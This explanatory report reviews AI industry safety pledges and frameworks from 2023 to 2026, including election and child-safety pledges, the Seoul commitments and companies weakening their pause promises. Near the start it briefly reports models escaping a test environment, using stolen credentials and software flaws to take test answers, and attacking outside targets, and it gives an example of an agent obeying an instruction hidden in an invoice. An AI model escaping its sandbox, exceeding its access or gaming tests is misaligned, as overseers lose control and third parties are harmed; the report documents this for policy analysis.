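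Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presented a choice between defences built on open models and defences inside "a few opaque systems". Nvidia would profit from the first, because it sells chips to almost everyone who runs AI models, and open models let more organisations run their own. *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* (Patience, Montenegro and Ashley, 2026) linked the launch to both Nvidia's business ambitions and the political fight over open weights.

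The founders had a strong recent example. On 21 July, six days before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers. Four days after the launch, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests that it had mistakenly left connected to the internet. These incidents show that models with private weights can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses them, but not that publishing the weights would have made anyone safer. The companies had probably begun planning the alliance before OpenAI's disclosure, since six days is a short time to organise dozens of founders.

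On 4 August the new alliance proposed guidelines called Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). SAFE is meant to give organisations a confidential way to report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. For example, a hospital might report that its billing agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice and sent out patient records. If a bank and an airline reported similar failures, the alliance could warn others who might be affected and recommend a common fix.

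SAFE was still open for comments when SiliconANGLE described it, so it had no record to judge. It would depend on companies volunteering embarrassing information. In eight days the alliance had grown to more than 120 organisations, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. For instance, Hugging Face could use SAFE to report what OpenAI's models did to its servers, but only OpenAI could explain how they escaped.

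Microsoft belongs to both the AI Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon contributed two software tools to the alliance's work. Neither company seems to see the two groups as alternatives. Both sell computing services to customers who use open and closed models, so they have less reason to choose a side.

### Why rivals agreed on protocols for agents

The same rivals have cooperated more easily on technical protocols for AI agents. An agent that books a meeting or searches a company's records has to connect to other software. If five developers each build their own connector for each of 100 programs, they have to build 500 connectors. With one shared protocol, each developer and each program adds support once, for a total of 105 implementations.

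Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and by April 2025 OpenAI and Google had both said they would support it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an open-source agent. The foundation had 247 members in August 2026 and 305 in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named Ant Group, a large Chinese financial technology company, among its latest members. The Frontier Model Forum still has no Chinese member.

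OpenAI and Google adopted a competitor's protocol within months. They had a good commercial reason, because a company that rejects the common protocol loses access to the tools other people have built for it. With safety testing, by contrast, a company can benefit from doing less than its rivals. Protocols are also easier to check, because a connector either works or fails, whereas outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company tested a model thoroughly.

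The number of members is weaker evidence for this explanation, because the Forum deliberately admits only frontier developers and joining a large open alliance may require little effort. A shared protocol also does not make agents safe, and it can increase the damage from a misbehaving agent by connecting it to more systems.

Still, companies probably find it easier to cooperate on safety when cooperating also saves them money or helps them sell. Cybersecurity firms in the Open Secure AI Alliance can sell products built on its shared tools, and with a common jailbreak score, each developer doesn't have to invent its own. Forum members would have less to gain from publishing those scores, because customers could switch to a competitor after seeing a severe rating.

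## 2024: pledges on election deepfakes and sexual abuse imagery

While the Frontier Model Forum worked on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, many AI companies signed pledges about fake pictures, video and sound. In February 2024 they promised to counter deceptive AI content in elections, and in April to stop their models from producing sexual images of children. In September a smaller group promised to curb sexual images of people who had not consented. Each pledge dealt with a single harm, so it should have been easier to keep and check than the broad White House commitments of 2023.

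### How to mark AI-made media

The first two pledges rest partly on content provenance, which means recording where a piece of media came from. It works in three steps:

1. *Signed metadata.* The developer attaches a record to each image stating which tool made it, and signs the record cryptographically. If someone edits the record, the signature no longer matches. Most large developers use a shared standard called C2PA.
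2. *Invisible watermark.* The developer also changes the pixels or sound slightly, in a pattern people don't notice. A screenshot leaves the metadata behind but may still carry the watermark.
3. *Detection.* A social network looks for the record and the watermark, and labels the post if it finds either. Otherwise it can only guess from the look of the image. A missing mark proves nothing, since many models add none.

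The large closed developers do the first step fairly consistently. Wang and colleagues found that six of the eight White House signatories with image or sound models sat on C2PA's steering committee. OpenAI has said it attaches C2PA metadata to everything its image tools produce, and Google requires a robust method such as its SynthID watermark in products that make audio or video. But adoption in open-source releases is "nearly zero", according to *Safety by Design* (2025) by Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse.

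Labels also have to survive reposting, and there is much less evidence on whether they do. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real. One video can't show how often this happens, but the result suggests that labeling often fails because of the platform rather than the developer. Watermarks should last longer than metadata, though experts told CyberScoop in 2024 that they were immature and easy to bypass.

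The Partnership on AI had been working on these questions since 2019. Its Synthetic Media Framework, published in 2023, advises companies that build the tools, people who create content and platforms that distribute it on consent, labelling and harmful uses. Each of the 18 signatories, among them Adobe, the BBC and the dating app Bumble, had to write a case study of how they applied it. This requirement is more useful than those in most pledges, because a case study can expose a failure. In its case study, Meta described how its "made with AI" label angered creators who had made only minor edits.

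Claire Leibowicz, who led the work, said in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that Meta, Google and OpenAI had referred to the framework when they developed their own practices. She didn't name any practice they changed. She also said that labels have limits because people who make child abuse images will not label them, so developers have to prevent the harm earlier.

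### The Munich accord on elections

Twenty companies signed the election accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They included Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and Elon Musk's X, as PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported. The companies agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against AI content that deceives voters, such as a fake recording of a candidate. The number of signatories later grew to 27.

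The accord has eight commitments. Companies would develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it, for example with labels. They would also share methods with each other, publish their policies, consult civil society and educate the public. The accord addresses a narrow harm, but most of its commitments are as loose as those of 2023. A company could meet the commitment to educate the public, for instance, by running one media-literacy campaign.

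The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). About 85 per cent of the companies gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to them in May 2024. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's questions that December. Six companies did all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

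Across the three rounds, the companies that reported covered about two-thirds of the commitments on average. Some answers were substantive, such as Google's description of a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but did not explain what they did. Stability AI, which makes image models, cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation.

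Even these results are generous, because the reviewers accepted the companies' claims without checking them. They could identify a company that reported nothing, but could not detect exaggeration. The accord had no auditor, no agreed measures and no role for outside groups in checking compliance. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

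On this evidence, the companies partly kept the accord, but it is unclear whether it protected any election. The Brennan Center knew of no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed a major result in 2024. That could be because of the companies' precautions or because such fakes persuade fewer people than many feared.

### The midterms of 2026

The accord's full name limits it to the 2024 elections, and the companies published their last progress reports that September, two months before the American vote. AI-made advertising had become far more common by the midterms of November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads.

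The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 per cent of the ads did not disclose their use of AI.

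These figures don't show that AI companies would have broken the accord if it had still applied. The accord covered deceptive content, and an ad that uses AI in place of stock footage of a factory may not deceive anyone. But some of the ads were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue.

Responsibility for labeling is also divided. Suppose a campaign makes a video with a model that adds metadata and a watermark, then buys time on local television. The developer has done what it promised, but viewers see no label unless the campaign adds one, and whether it must do so depends on the state. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blamed a patchwork of state laws for many of the missing disclosures. A pledge by developers and platforms could not require campaigns to add labels,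 since the campaigns never signed it.

### The child-safety principles

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit concerned with responsible technology, organised the April pledge. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI, Metaphysic (which makes visual effects for films) and Civitai (a site where people share image models). Invoke, which sells image-generation software, joined in July. Musk's xAI is not on the list published by Thorn (2024).

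The principles cover a model's whole life, but three promises matter most for developers:

- *Training data.* Companies remove child sexual abuse material from the data and report it to the authorities. They also deal with data that mixes ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography, because a model can learn to combine the two.
- *Testing.* They test throughout development whether a model can produce abuse material, as far as the law allows, and use the results to improve it.
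- *Hosting.* They assess their own models before making them available, and try to keep other people's abusive models off their platforms.

The companies also agreed to report on their progress. Thorn published the first annual report, covering the year to April 2025, by Portnoff and Simpson (2025), *Safety by Design*. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred readers to reports of their own. Others answered a survey:

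| Company | What it reported | Gaps and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Filtered training data at several stages, found abuse material in 2025 and reported it. Evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024 | No figure for how much it found |
| Anthropic | Tested every deployed model | Still setting up a check of training data against known abuse images |
| Meta | Filtered most training data and tested its models | Exempted data from platforms it judged to have adequate safeguards |
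| OpenAI | Removed abuse material from training data and tested all types of model | No figures on either |
| Mistral AI | Filtered all its training data for nudity | Had not confirmed what safeguards its supplier of image models used |
| Civitai | Removed 282 models able to produce abuse material | Did not test new models before hosting them |

Thorn did not audit any of this. It compared a company's practice with its promises only if the company agreed, and on these three subjects there is no such comparison for Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The gaps are therefore best documented at the smaller companies that agreed. In one serious case, Civitai still offered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that was the most popular among offenders on the dark web in late 2024, and was only testing ways to make most of them safer.

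Some of the reported figures are also weaker than they look. Mistral counted all its datasets as audited because it had run a nudity filter over them. Thorn warns that such filters can miss abuse material, which may be of poor quality or show no nudity. American law also limits testing, because it forbids anyone to create this material, even to check whether a model can. Thorn wants governments and companies to set up lawful ways to test models.

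Still, the principles may have changed what companies did. They encourage companies to describe child-safety measures in the documents that accompany a model, and Anthropic added such a section to its model cards during the first year. Invoke joined in July 2024, and by October it was monitoring users' prompts and had reported 73 of them. Neither company has shown that it acted because of the pledge, but each step matches a specific promise and followed soon after it.

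Regular reporting also revealed delays. In October 2024 Civitai and Metaphysic both admitted they had made no progress since July, citing other priorities, and Metaphysic admitted the same in January, according to Thorn (2025). Thorn has since moved from quarterly to annual reports, which it describes as for companies that "choose to participate", although all the companies had promised to report. The companies partly kept the principles, and the evidence for this is better than for the Munich accord.

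### The commitments on image-based abuse

On 12 September 2024 the White House (2024) announced three more commitments, this time covering sexual images of children and of adults, where the images of adults were made or shared without consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly, to test their models repeatedly against producing such images, and to remove nude images from training data. Common Crawl, a non-profit that supplies data copied from the web, made only the first promise because it doesn't build models.

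Wang and colleagues considered this design better than the 2023 one because it matched each organisation's duties to its role. Such commitments are harder to satisfy with irrelevant actions. The promise about nude images is also specific enough that an auditor with access to the data could verify whether it was kept.

The design was better in only some respects. Companies would remove nude images "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", so each could decide that its own model needed them. The White House also set no deadline and required no progress reports. It mostly listed things Meta was already doing, such as removing accounts used for sexual extortion, although Wang and colleagues cite Meta as an example of a company with duties suited to its business. Meta, Google, Stability AI and xAI did not join the three commitments on training and testing. Anthropic and Cohere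 did, but their models produced text, so there was little risk of them generating such pictures.

There is little evidence of what followed. Anthropic told Thorn that it was adopting measures to keep non-consensual images out of its training data, and had begun to filter sexual content from images collected on the web. That suggests Anthropic partly kept the promise. The other companies have not given outsiders enough information to judge whether they did.

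### Grok and the companies that did not sign

The largest scandal over sexualised AI images involved xAI, which had signed neither pledge on the subject. In December 2025 it gave all users of its chatbot, Grok, tools to generate and edit images. People on X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

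The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X's owner had once sued, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images over a slightly longer period, including 23,000 of children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, about 0.5 per cent, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. Sampling error alone means the figure for children could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so many of the three million images were not explicit, but the people in them had often not agreed to any such picture.

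On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users. About a week later it barred users from asking its public account for images of real people in revealing clothes, but people could still make sexual content in Grok's app and on its website. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. Virginia argued that most major developers had designed their products to prevent such images and that xAI had declined to (Rankin 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Grok's published instructions included one to "assume good intent". The company replied that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

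No signatory is known to have produced such images on anything like this scale. But the pledges probably explain little of the difference, because most of the companies that signed already restricted sexual content, while xAI had advertised Grok as willing to answer questions that other systems refused. Signing also did not always prevent such images. Reuters reported in August 2025 that chatbots imitating celebrities on Meta's platforms had produced intimate pictures of real women and a shirtless picture of a 16-year-old actor. Meta, which had signed the Thorn principles, said its tools should not have made them.

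### Did narrow promises do better?

Pledges benefited more from naming specific acts and having someone to report to than from covering a narrow subject. The Munich accord concerned only elections, yet a company could satisfy much of it with almost any relevant activity. The Thorn principles concerned an equally narrow harm, but they named specific steps, and Thorn kept asking companies whether they had taken them. Companies also had little reason to refuse these principles, because possessing child abuse material is a crime and no respectable customer wants a model that makes it. Sexual images of adults are a harder test of cooperation, since a company can attract users by allowing what its rivals forbid.

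Laws have begun to cover companies that didn't sign the pledges. In August 2026 Minnesota banned apps and websites that let people make sexual images of others without consent, with fines of $500,000, and xAI failed to block the law (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). Thorn says it helped get the European Union's code of practice for AI to require companies to document how they remove child abuse material from training data. Virginia's lawsuit accuses Musk's companies of stripping out "industry-standard safeguards". If the state wins, the safeguards other developers chose to adopt could become a standard for judging what xAI owed its users.

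## 2023 to 2026: company pledges at the government summits, from Bletchley and Seoul to New Delhi

The pledges on deepfakes and abuse imagery addressed existing harms. Governments also wanted promises about disasters that had not happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They sought these promises at summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The most demanding promise came in Seoul, where companies said they would decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable and would not build or release a model that exceeded it.

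### Bletchley and early access for testers

Before the Bletchley summit, several large developers publicly described their safety policies at the British government's request. At the summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The main tester was to be Britain's new AI Safety Institute, a government office that examines models for dangerous abilities.

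This promise was easier to check than most, because it only required finding out whether the institute had a model before its launch. In late April 2024, almost six months after the summit, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet provided access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

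Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the institute tested OpenAI's o1 before its launch that December. The companies partly kept their promise of access, though they started late. The promise probably changed what Anthropic and OpenAI did, since the institute had no legal power to demand an American company's unreleased model.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

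On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

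The list was broader than the White House's, since it included xAI and a Chinese developer. The signatories also repeated most of the White House promises. The new part was a set of duties under three headings, or "outcomes", which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces:

- *Managing risk.* Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples. They also describe their safeguards and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold.
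- *Accountability.* They assign people and money to all this and keep reviewing how they govern it.
- *Transparency.* They report publicly on what they have done, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

In the pause pledge, which comes under the first heading, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. By the next summit, in France, each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these duties.

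For example, a company might decide under its framework that it would be intolerable for its model to help a biology student make a known pathogen. It then tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company must guard the weights more closely and add filters that block such requests. If people keep getting around the filters and the company can't fix them, it must not release the model. If thieves could easily steal the weights, the company must stop training the model, because it would be dangerous even unreleased.

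The companies kept a lot of discretion. Each one sets its own thresholds, and Tech Monitor noted that they had not agreed on a common, precise definition. They can withhold information from the public if it is commercially sensitive enough. Their approaches "may evolve", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. This flexibility applies to every duty under the three headings, so a company could arguably rewrite its pause pledge and still comply.

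The following day, technology companies made a separate and much vaguer pledge. In the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, they acknowledged their responsibilities and affirmed the values of safety, innovation and inclusivity.

### Who published a framework, and when

Of the first 16 companies to sign, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records. The other 13 had almost nine months to write one before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025.

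Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR's (2025) count looks better because METR checked only whether each company had a framework. Meta, for example, had published one a week before the deadline, but the Midas Project did not think it covered everything Meta had promised. By March 2025, METR had found twelve frameworks, ten from the original 16 signatories and two from later signatories, Magic and Nvidia.

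Then progress stopped. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, shows where all 20 signatories stand:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published another kind of document (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a safety framework for AI that runs on devices) |
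| Published nothing of the kind (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) confirmed that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no public framework. It did not assess the other four companies. Some of the six might argue that they don't build frontier models, which the commitments define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But all six accepted the deadline, and none is known to have publicly withdrawn.

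The companies therefore partly kept their promise to publish, and the promise probably changed what several of them did. Only three had a framework before Seoul, and nine more had one by the month after the deadline. European rules then in preparation may have added pressure. The European Union and California now require large developers to have such frameworks.

### The parallel commitments in China

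None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. Chinese companies have instead made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. The current version dates from July 2025.

The companies promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risks throughout a model's life. They also promised to take precautions with open-source releases, protect their training data from tampering, and monitor the software and hardware that their systems run on. The Future of Life Institute found nothing in the commitments about turning the baselines, which sound similar to the Seoul thresholds, into measurable tests. Its summary of the safeguards that the commitments require includes no promise to halt work on a dangerous model.

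One of the Institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Reviewers also criticised the three Chinese companies in the index for leaving extreme risks to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". That approach could work if the government had strict rules, but the Institute found no binding Chinese rule on how companies should reduce the risks they identify, only a voluntary standard and policy guidance.

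Outsiders can't tell whether the companies kept most of these promises, but they can see how much each company discloses, and Zhipu discloses more than the others. It was the only Chinese company to answer the Institute's survey, and reviewers credited it with some safety research and a system for responding to incidents.

### How good the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, and advice on how to improve.

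Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers calculated that a company would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best practice any competitor had promised on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
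| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

The low scores for setting limits are partly excusable, because nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a model will help cause an epidemic. Even the best practices combined score only 28 per cent. But a company can improve its governance without any scientific advance, for example by appointing a risk officer or hiring an auditor. Only Anthropic documented a post similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

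The other common gaps were these:

- Most companies had almost no process for finding kinds of risk they hadn't already listed.
- Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.
- Plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developer's wishes were mostly descriptions of research still to do.
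- Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and left it unclear who would decide.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, and they used a very high standard, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that took airlines decades. A score of 18 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a company broke 82 per cent of its promises. But the second gap matters particularly for Seoul, because the signatories had promised thresholds clear enough to assess whether a model had crossed them.

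The companies also set different thresholds for what counts as a disaster. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's definition starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. A cyberattack on a power grid that killed 500 people and caused $5 billion in damage would therefore meet xAI's threshold for catastrophe but not OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

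Several frameworks left out part of the Seoul pledge to stop both development and deployment if necessary. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI, for instance, set conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere set neither.

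### The index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their conduct as well as their frameworks. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The staff sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, each choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

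| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The Future of Life Institute also gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage, but a C is consistent with how it rounds the other scores down.

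The Institute is itself an advocate. It organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and whether the company completed the Institute's own survey. The experts graded independently, but some also campaign for stricter rules.

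SaferAI's study and the index both rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI. The broad pattern is still believable because much of it rests on facts anyone can check, such as whether Mistral has published a framework.

The index's most important finding about Seoul is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both halves of the pledge. Readers can compare much of the wording themselves to check the Institute's finding.

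### Paris and New Delhi turn to other subjects

The governments that had collected the Seoul promises did little to enforce them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* noted that discussion in Paris centred on the benefits of AI more than its risks, leaving the Seoul goals in doubt. Companies made no new joint promise there about severe risks, though they did back other projects. Google, OpenAI and others supported a new organisation that makes free tools for online child safety, and dozens of technology companies joined a coalition on AI's environmental effects.

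India hosted the next summit in February 2026. There, large developers and Indian start-ups promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI, which could help governments study its effects on jobs. They also promised to improve the testing of models in more languages, which would be particularly useful in India, where people speak many languages. Neither pledge has much to do with the intolerable risks that companies had discussed in Seoul.

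More recent pledges were made outside the summits. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House commitment on audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles had hosted a meeting on AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles to encourage a "human-centred approach", according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It is too soon to tell whether the companies will follow them.

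### How the wording of the pause pledges changed

Anthropic changed its pledge on 24 February 2026, within a week of the New Delhi summit. Its policy had long required a matching set of safeguards when a model reached a certain level of ability. The third set, ASL-3, protects against people with basic scientific training who want help with weapons, and against criminals who want to steal the weights. If Anthropic was training a model that needed ASL-3 security and did not have it ready, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

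Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards for future models are now in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case for the safety of its own models.

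Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help design a pandemic virus, and its safeguards need six more months of work. If Anthropic is a year ahead of everyone else, it promises to wait. If two rivals have similar models and both have shown that theirs are safe, it promises to wait until its own safeguards are as good. But neither promise applies if one of the rivals is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether it is, which is also when a company is under the most pressure to hurry.

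The old policy had an exception too, in a footnote to the 2025 version. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then have to admit how much risk AI systems posed, including Anthropic's, and press the US government to act. So the change in 2026 was partly a change in the default. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it could point to a reckless competitor, but now has to pause only if it can show that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

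Meta made a similar change. In its 2025 framework, quoted by METR, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Under the April 2026 version, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, one of two executives decides whether to ask for more tests, "require additional mitigations or improvements, or approve the model for deployment". Meta still has a critical threshold, but reviewers judged that the company had retreated from its commitment to pause.

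OpenAI made its change earlier, in April 2025. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. Under the second, OpenAI will not release a highly capable model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". But it may relax its safeguards in response to what other developers release. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other developers. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

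The Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. Under version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, Google releases a model once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The reviewers could not establish which body can stop a release against executives' wishes.

### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

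Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped while others continued, the danger would remain, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

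Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. First, tests had been inconclusive. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted slowly, and politicians had become more interested in growth and competition. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards needed for future models. RAND, a research institute, had written that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

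These points are serious, especially the third. A company that promises to stop until it achieves something impossible is promising to stop indefinitely, and it would probably abandon that promise when the time came. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels of safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Admitting the problem in advance was more honest. Anthropic also explained its reasons publicly, as the Seoul commitments require when a company changes its approach.

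But the argument about a lone pause is weaker than it seems. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and careless rivals carried on, had not yet arisen, and it already had an exception for reckless rivals. The stronger argument for the new policy is that nobody, including Anthropic and its competitors, can judge the thresholds reliably.

Conditional promises can also weaken protection if everyone makes them. For example, if three companies have filters that block 99, 95 and 80 per cent of dangerous requests, the first might decide that it only needs to stay ahead of the weakest and settle for 85. The second might then see no reason to spend money on staying at 95. Both could still point to a company with a worse filter, but the public would be less protected. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges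 whether it has risen. The index's reviewers saw such conditions in all the main developers' frameworks and warned of a race to the bottom.

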